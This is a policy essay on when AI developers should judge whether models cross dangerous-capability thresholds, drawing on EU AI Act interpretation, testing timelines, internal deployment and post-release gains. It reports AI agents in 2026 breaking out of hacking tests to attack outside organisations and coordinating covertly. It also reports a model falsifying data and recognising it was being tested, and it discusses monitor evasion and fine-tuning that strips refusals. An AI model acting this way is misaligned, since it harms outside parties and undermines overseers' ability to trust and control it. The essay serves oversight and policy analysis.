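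In one test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to its threshold to leave open whether Opus 4 had crossed it. It did rule out the next level up, so the determination still set an upper limit on the model's capability.

OpenAI had used "cannot rule out" as a temporary answer about Astra and replaced it within a month. Anthropic released a model on that basis, which spared the company a long argument over an ambiguous result and gave the public the same protection as a positive finding would have. Over several releases, however, the tests can become too easy for current models. Developers then can't rule out the threshold for any new model, and the determination becomes a formality. OpenAI's tests for "High" in biology are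 close to that point. Safeguards stay in place when every new model crosses the threshold, but crossing it no longer indicates that anything has changed.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of its behaviour in internal tests, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. The decision was not about capability. OpenAI had already released a "Critical" model with safeguards to match, so the same rating for its successor would probably not have prevented the release.

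A policy based only on capability thresholds would have given OpenAI no reason to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. In the EU's Code, Samwald and colleagues give companies more room by letting them include a model's tendencies, as well as its abilities, when they define their risk tiers. The last weeks before release are a good time to measure those tendencies because late training can change them, as it seems to have done here. OpenAI could also act on the result without losing much. It gave up a product launch, but it did not have to take the model away from customers who had built their work around it.

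### How long the testers had

Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI announced on Friday 7 August that it would work with outside testers and began the rollout on Thursday 3 September, with 18 business days in between. Even an outside tester who received Astra on the day of the announcement would have had fewer than 20 business days before the rollout.

Some testers had much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, with fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was probably being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that because of this and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

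AISI wanted to know whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning and actions. It found that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra could do much harder mathematics without writing down any reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. Both abilities could help a model avoid detection. But AISI did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. It cited limited testing time as one reason its testing lacked depth. OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection for Astra, and the outside check on that layer was unfinished when the rollout began.

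Short access limits some tests more than others. In one exercise, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester with time for only 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification, and could then have concluded only that the rate was probably below 1%. Fast access makes up for some of the lost time, because a computer can do 10,000 runs in two days. It helps less with interpreting the results, because someone still has to work out why the model behaved as it did. If a surprising result appears on the last day, testers have no time to follow it up.

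Competition makes longer access expensive for developers. Epoch AI has found that the lead in capability changes hands about every seven weeks. A company that finished its best model and then waited twenty business days, or four weeks, for outside testing would spend more than half its expected time in the lead without selling the model. It can avoid most of this delay by letting outsiders start earlier, on checkpoints from late in training, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Testers then have to check whether their early results still apply to the final version, but this takes less time than a first evaluation.

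The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate free access to a model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one the signatory has already assessed. This access helps signatories find what they missed, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to release the model.

### Tests that outlast a release cycle

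Some of the most useful evidence takes more than 20 business days to collect. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to test novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use language models or one that had only the internet.

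Few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks: 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without, or about nine people in total. The difference was not statistically significant. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Their advantage was mostly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

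This result is less alarming than that of the planning test for Opus 4, in which people using the model did about 2.5 times as well as those without it. The two studies measured different things, and someone who can write a good plan may still not know how to keep cells alive. If the difference holds up, quick tests on paper overstate how much models help in practice, and developers that rely on them raise false alarms. Developers can learn whether this is so only from the slower kind of study.

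But the trial was too small to settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 350 people in each group. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A larger trial would take longer, because it would need more laboratory space and supervisors or would have to run in several rounds.

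The paper appeared in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. At Epoch AI's rate, a different model would have become the most capable about five times in that period. A developer could not have used this trial to decide whether to release any of the models used in it, unless it was willing to wait most of a year.

Developers can still use slow trials in other ways, such as checking how well the quick tests predict laboratory success. If a model scores 60% on written questions about failed experiments, but people do no better in the laboratory with it than without it, a developer has some reason to raise the score at which it considers a model dangerous. Hong and colleagues' result gives a little support for doing so, but so few people finished the sequence that it would be a weak basis for relaxing any threshold.

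A developer can also apply the safeguards first and use a later trial to decide whether to keep them, which is effectively what the precautionary rating for Astra does. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about biology. This approach mostly hurts biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block. They may have to wait a long time, because the developer will probably be selling a different model by the time a trial clears the current one.

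A trial that clears one model does not clear its successor, which may be more capable. But if novices with a 2025 model had succeeded at three times the normal rate, a developer would have had good reason to assume at least the same of its 2026 models without running the trial again. Slow trials are therefore better at showing that a threshold has been crossed than that it has not, and a developer that wants to clear a new model for release has to rely mainly on faster, less realistic tests.

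## Should the determination come before a developer uses the model itself?

A determination made just before release can come months after the developer's own staff started using the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Waiting until release does little harm if the danger comes from customers, who have no access yet, but other dangers begin with internal use or even earlier.

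### Why release may be too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while its developer is still using it in-house or merely storing it. Cars, toys and medicines, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who use them, so companies test them before sale. METR compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

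Theft is the clearest case of a risk that a test before release does little about, because a thief needs only the weights and the risk exists as soon as a capable model does. METR notes that a developer can end most other risks by stopping whatever causes them. Withdrawing a model from sale ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use, as when OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks earlier in 2026. But stopping a training run leaves existing weights that could still be stolen. Even a determination before internal use would therefore come too late to guard against theft. The developer needs a forecast before training so that its security is ready in time.

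Staff could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report, describes how a company could use its most advanced models to gain unchecked power without outsiders noticing. A capability determination is a weak defence against this, because the people who make it may be the ones misusing the model. The determination could lead the company to limit what a single rogue employee can do, but it would not restrain the company's leaders. METR therefore wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, and wants developers to publish how they decide to build larger models and how they handle dangerous abilities. It accepts that some secrecy about models helps security.

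In Apollo's other scenario, a developer uses a model with unintended goals to design and train its successors, and loses control of the process. Several companies have thresholds for the ability to do AI research. The threshold in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind has a higher threshold, which a model reaches if it can replace any of the company's teams working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost.

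Few customers have enough chips to train a leading model, so the ability to automate AI research is most dangerous inside the company that built the model. If the company waits until just before release to test for this ability, the model may already have spent months working on its successor. This is now a practical question because OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month, based on its own measurements, that it had succeeded.

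Agents add a danger that depends on their permissions as well as their abilities. An agent that can only read a company's code can do less damage than one that can also change the code, run it and alter the monitoring systems. METR warned that agents pursuing unintended goals might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside machines or persuade people to help them. Testing the model alone could miss this risk, so testers should give the model the same tools and permissions that staff intend to give it.

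At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It considers testing before release probably necessary too, so a developer would make at least two determinations. The first can't come before all internal use, because someone has to use a model to test it.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

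On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured hacking tests, the earliest in April. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Both companies were testing their models at the time. A rule that required a determination before internal use would not by itself have prevented either incident, because a developer has to test a model first to gather the evidence for a determination.

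It is unclear whether either company had made a formal determination about the versions that broke out, but both had reason to expect strong hacking skills. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February. By May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was completing AISI's hacking tasks of eight hours or more.

A determination would have helped only if it had brought duties that covered the test. At OpenAI, it is mainly the "Critical" rating that brings such duties. If OpenAI had concluded from an earlier checkpoint that its next models might be "Critical", it would have had to strengthen its safeguards before the July test. It took this approach with Astra a few weeks later, when it acted because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold.

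A determination would probably have helped Anthropic less. Knowing how capable a model is does not correct a misconfigured test, though it might have prompted someone to recheck the configuration.

Developers could avoid the circularity by making a provisional determination. They would assume that a new model can hack at least as well as their best existing one, with a safety margin, and isolate it accordingly until testing is finished. This is a fairly small burden, since only the testers have to work under the restrictions. The assumption would also need to cover large groups of agents working together, because a limit based on what one agent can do may be too low for 700 agents.

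### Does the EU's AI Act apply inside the company?

The Act's articles do not explicitly say whether internal use of general-purpose models is covered. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market and to those that place AI systems on the market or "put them into service". A system is a model combined with other software, such as an interface and tools.

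Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is on the market or in service. A developer that never places its model on the market also appears to have no duties, because a provider of a model is defined as someone who places it on the market.

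Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes this view of the July incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, he said the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service.

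The European Commission nevertheless starts a model's lifecycle at pre-training and expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risk throughout it. The two positions are compatible if the lifecycle determines only how far back the duties reach for a model that the Act covers, not which models it covers. Pistillo also separates these questions. Under this reading, a developer that intends to sell its model would have duties from the start of pre-training. But if a developer has not decided whether to sell, its duties during the same training would depend on its intentions, and it could later claim that it had never planned to sell.

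Recital 97 deals with internal use more directly, though recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot override them. The recital, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes four relevant points:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes, provided these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
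- Systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.
- The definition of a general-purpose model should exclude any model whose "sole purpose", until it goes on the market, is research, development or prototyping.

The point about systemic-risk models comes straight after the exemption for internal processes, so the natural reading is that providers of those models cannot use the exemption. A developer could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that begin when a model goes on the market. The recital's exclusion is also limited by the words "sole purpose", which Article 3(63) does not contain. If a company uses a prototype both for experiments and to write the software it sells, the recital does not exclude the prototype, but the company can argue that the article does. The article prevails if the two conflict.

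In section 3.1.2 of its guidelines, the Commission turns the recital's exemption into an example of placing on the market. A model counts as placed on the market when a company uses it internally and that use either is essential to a product or service that others receive or affects people's rights in the EU. Using an unreleased model to choose between job applicants in Paris would probably qualify. A model that wrote much of the code for a product sold in Europe might count as essential to that product, but the Commission does not give this example and asks for a case-by-case assessment. It also does not explain whether a systemic-risk model has to meet these conditions to count as placed on the market.

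Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use. He cites the Commission's example but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", without the conditions that follow, so the example supports him less than he suggests. His better argument is that internal models usually need tools and an interface to be useful, which makes them parts of systems. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and under recital 97 a model in such a system counts as placed on the market.

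He adds that if these models were excluded, the Act would, oddly, cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt those built on the most capable general ones.

This argument has two weak points. First, it relies on a recital to extend Article 2, which mentions putting into service only for systems, not models, and a court might hesitate to go that far. Second, it is unclear what "in the Union" requires. A company based in California might have duties only if staff in its European offices use the model. Pistillo suggests that the Act could also apply if the company shares the results of the model's research with its European staff, because Article 2 covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, but he calls the whole matter an open question.

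Developers might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and puts into service only for "scientific research and development". If AI research counts as scientific research, this could exempt the models that most worry Apollo and METR. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because a general-purpose model is not built for a single purpose and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

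Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product research from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place at full production scale. By analogy, a small model trained with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model that improves a company's training methods would not. He acknowledges that some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is enormous, and that a discovery made for its own sake may end up in the next commercial model.

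Discussing the summer's incidents, a Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny, the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU.

This approach lets the Commission act against a developer after an escape, but it gives the developer no clear duty to prevent one. It also fits awkwardly with the definition of placing on the market, which involves supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, because nobody supplied the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

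The Commission may have a firmer argument in its own guidelines, which treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. If the agents ran on a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would cover them even during a test. This argument would not work for an entirely new model. In Anthropic's case, the duty might cover Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 if they were already on the EU market when they broke out, but probably not the internal model.

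| Situation | Narrow reading of the articles | Commission's position | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests a new model that it plans to release | No duties yet | Lifecycle has begun, but no enforcement during testing | Testing itself is exempt; other duties may still reach back before release |
| Staff in California use an unreleased model to build its successor | No duties | Covered if essential to a product or service, or if it affects rights in the EU | Possibly covered if the results are used in the EU |
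| Staff in Dublin use the same model | No duties | Same conditions | Covered |
| Model escapes from a test and harms a company with EU customers | No duties | Act becomes enforceable | Not discussed |

OpenAI and Anthropic have not waited for a court to settle this before talking to the Commission. They told it about the July incidents before making them public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Formal reporting has been less consistent. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It did not file one after its agents attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv notes that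 the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says such requests cover what a company must provide to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. A company that believes it has no duties during testing could therefore dispute requests about its tests.

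The Commission's power to recall models is also of limited use here, because the Commission cannot recall a model that was never on the European market.

Regulators' supervision also depends on access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 the Commission had no hands-on access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and Astra, according to Cornelißen. California's law avoids part of the problem by explicitly covering large developers' internal use.

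### Reviews before internal use

Some developers already review models before using them internally. OpenAI, for example, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. But such a review can come late enough to disrupt work. In August, many workloads were already using Astra when engineers had to move them to safer systems. OpenAI might have avoided much of this disruption by starting with stricter systems on the basis of a forecast.

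Anthropic's determination for Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of employees who were already using the model. Experienced users know things that a short test cannot reveal, such as whether the model makes mistakes that take hours to find. But a company that waits for their opinions has to allow internal use before it makes the determination. It could let a few researchers use the model on isolated systems and survey them before giving it to the rest of the company.

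A developer can also test its defences without knowing exactly how capable the model is. In 2026, METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for ways that a hostile Claude model could start running unauthorised copies of AI systems in the company without getting caught. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes this as part of a wider study of unreleased models, in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also collaborated. Wiblin calls it the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

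A human tester is a reasonable stand-in for a future model. If a skilled tester finds a way around the monitoring, the developer has a reason to fix the gap before knowing whether the model could do the same. A tester's failure to find one is weaker evidence that the monitoring works, since 700 agents can try far more approaches than one person can in three weeks.

Delaying internal use has drawbacks, including for safety researchers, who need the newest model to study how it behaves, look for ways around its safeguards and build tools that monitor it. OpenAI's September pause also stopped evaluations that could have shown how safe its most capable models were.

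Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, and a new model would make every researcher 20% more productive. If everyone's access were delayed by four weeks, the company would lose the equivalent of 800 weeks of one researcher's work, including 40 weeks of safety work. If the company gave the safety researchers access on isolated systems immediately, it could avoid much of the loss to safety research while keeping the model away from the other 950.

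This fits METR's request for tests before "widespread" internal use. The company can expand the model's permissions just as gradually, perhaps letting staff ask it questions before letting agents change code or reach the internet. Each step requires only enough evidence to justify the access it adds.

The other 760 researcher-weeks are harder to save. They matter most to a company whose model is very good at AI research, because that company expects to gain the most from using the model immediately. It also has the most reason to finish its determination before using the model, since a mistake could affect every model that the new one helps build.

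## How can fine-tuning, scaffolds and longer runs push a released model over a threshold?

A model can become more capable after release through further training by its developer, fine-tuning by anyone who has the weights, better scaffolds or longer runs. Scaffolds and longer runs don't change the weights, so people may get more out of the same model the testers evaluated.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

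Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such gains. They reviewed published results on techniques applied after a model's initial training, from web browsing to better prompts. The results were not directly comparable, since ten more points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten more on a knowledge test.

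They therefore converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute the developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family is estimated to need compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′ divided by C.

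Suppose a threshold lies at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and a released model stands at 2.5×10^25, a factor of 4 below it. A technique that multiplies the model's effective compute by 5 lifts it to 1.25×10^26, over the threshold, while one with a gain of 3 lifts it only to 7.5×10^25. Two techniques with gains of 3 each would take the model over if their gains multiplied, and even if they overlapped considerably, because the model needs a combined gain of only 4. Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the combined gain from multiple techniques would be, although researchers had already combined several of them successfully.

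Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20:

- Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute on tests of facts and mathematics. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.
- Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than 9 on many tests. It needed no training but made each answer about ten times as expensive.
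- Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and letting a second model pick the best was worth more than 26, at about 200 times the usual cost per answer.

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model.

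The team ran no experiments of its own and had little confidence in any single figure, but it thought the figures were informative as a group. Each gain also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. In the worked example, the technique's gain of 5 must therefore be in the field the threshold covers. For example, a calculator that gives a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not bring a model closer to a threshold for hacking.

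The 2023 figures are also a poor guide to how much a current model can still improve. Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a 2026 model already has some of these gains when testers evaluate it.

A threshold on raw training compute captures almost none of these improvements. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP using 1% more compute, the total rises to 5.05×10^24, about half the EU's figure, even if the result performs like a model trained with five times as much. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety margin instead. If the developer in the worked example had set its trigger at one-fifth of the threshold, or 2×10^25, the model would have needed the safeguards on release day.

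### Further training by the developer

The developer is best placed to improve a released model because it has the weights, the training data and the infrastructure already running. One way is to do more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing the model's score on a hard mathematics test rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the chart.

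Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a model that improved while keeping the same name. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested it on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

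Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. By May, AISI reported that this checkpoint had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower and had got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computers.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck alone would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five if the two were equally good at The Last Ones. Luck is a less likely explanation given the Cooling Tower result, which points the same way on a different task. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, so on this task the newer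 checkpoint's lead over its predecessor was as large as its lead over a rival company's leading model.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic also rolled out the newer, improved checkpoint to the partners who had access to Mythos Preview. Those partners would have learned little about the checkpoint they were now using from a determination about the first one. AISI does not say what Anthropic had changed or what the change cost.

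### Fine-tuning by others

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who trains the model further. Bengio and colleagues note that people can fine-tune such a model for harmful uses or undo its safety training, though many users will lack the skill or motive.

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how far fine-tuning could raise the model's capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability.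 They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The fine-tuned model improved substantially in biology but still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one internal test, where it led by one point. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

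The extra training did very little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what the original training had left undone. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, browsing rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on hacking could not fix these weaknesses. By this account, fine-tuning adds most when the developer has left an ability undeveloped or blocked it, for example by training the model to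 refuse.

The study tried to estimate a worst case but may have underestimated it, because its training sets were fairly small and its scaffolds simple. Wallace and colleagues also did not try training the model on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out, as an attacker could. They suspected that this would bring no quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

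*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for filtering. In one study, a model trained without text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models protected by later safety training. OpenAI may have seen so little effect because it mostly reduced the amount of biological text, by about half in several datasets, rather than removing it.

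OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned in the same way, which understates what those models could do. gpt-oss therefore probably added even less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggests. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together bring open-weight models to "High" or "Critical" without any one of them standing out.

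The hacking result was soon out of date. On 23 July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an assessment that compared an open-weight model, apparently Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with leading closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which describes the assessment, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. The assessment used different networks from OpenAI's, so the scores are not comparable. Still, an attacker who fine-tuned a 2026 open-weight model would start with general skills that gpt-oss lacked, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to the lack of those skills.

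Researchers have agreed on the need for such tests faster than on how to do them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a worst-case evaluation under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release, and asks developers to consider the full range of versions others might make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The same problem affects models trained on biological sequences, where *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune the published weights on public data. If a model stays below a threshold after one round of hostile fine-tuning, its developer has learned only what one team could do with one budget.

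### Scaffolds and tools

Building a scaffold doesn't require the model's weights or a training run, so customers of a hosted model can do it too. Two examples from 2024 show how much difference a scaffold could already make.

Language models did badly on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests published by Meta, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, thought the tests were unrealistically hard because a model had to answer at once without showing any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024) built Naptime, a scaffold that let a model read through the code, run programs, see the results and try again. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

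On the first group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with the original prompt even when it had twenty attempts, and 0.71 on its first attempt with the Naptime scaffold, so most of the gain came from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.19 without the scaffold and 0.21 with it, given twenty attempts each time. A developer therefore cannot assume that a scaffold that barely helped its last model will barely help its new one.

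Some of the improvement came from an unintended and much easier flaw in many of the second group's programs. When Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it scored without the scaffold.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Palisade solved 95% of a well-known set of high-school-level hacking challenges. Earlier teams had reached 29% and 72%. The Palisade group used only better prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts, and solved many challenges within one or two steps. Newer models may account for part of the rise, but the scaffold was so simple that many customers could have built it. If a developer had set a threshold at 50% on this test, the 29% result would have fallen below it and the other two above it.

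Two years later a scaffold made almost as large a difference to a much stronger model. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs tests of general reasoning, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In this test the model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

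The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other scaffold uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. The best run cost about $19,000 in OpenAI's scaffold and about $26,000 in the standard one. With the reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's scaffold, 34 points more than it scored in the standard one with reasoning at its maximum.

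The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises how the higher figure was reported. Press coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard scaffold. With that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous lead but smaller than the headline implied. Anyone who compares a new model with a threshold set on an older one can make the same mistake if the scaffolds differ.

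The two Astra scores are good evidence that memory can decide whether a model completes a long task, and that better software can supply that memory without new training. They don't directly measure dangerous abilities. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. A long cyberattack also depends on remembering what has worked so far, so a similar scaffold would plausibly help, but someone would have to measure this on a hacking test. OpenAI had its scaffold before release and could test with it, but it is harder to allow for one that a customer invents six months later.

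### Longer runs

A model that can check its work and try again will often eventually succeed at a task it fails on the first attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that many earlier models lost track of what they were doing, so longer runs helped little and testers could cut them short without missing much. This began to change for hacking tasks with models released in November 2025, which made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

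AISI measures the budget in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. The success rates it measures rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each. If a developer had set its threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and a test that stopped at 10 million would miss the crossing.

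Such runs are affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10, and its most expensive cost less than $60. Testers spend more in total because they repeat many tasks many times, an expense that an attacker with one target does not have.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI had estimated in February that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate new models would take about 13 months to produce the same increase. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail.

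The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens a model needs to do it. AISI estimates thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those are usually the ones that matter for a hacking threshold. As token prices fall, users can afford longer runs of the same model, so a task that would have cost too much on release day may be affordable a year later.

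The effect is much weaker in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than testers normally allow:

| Test | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
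| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

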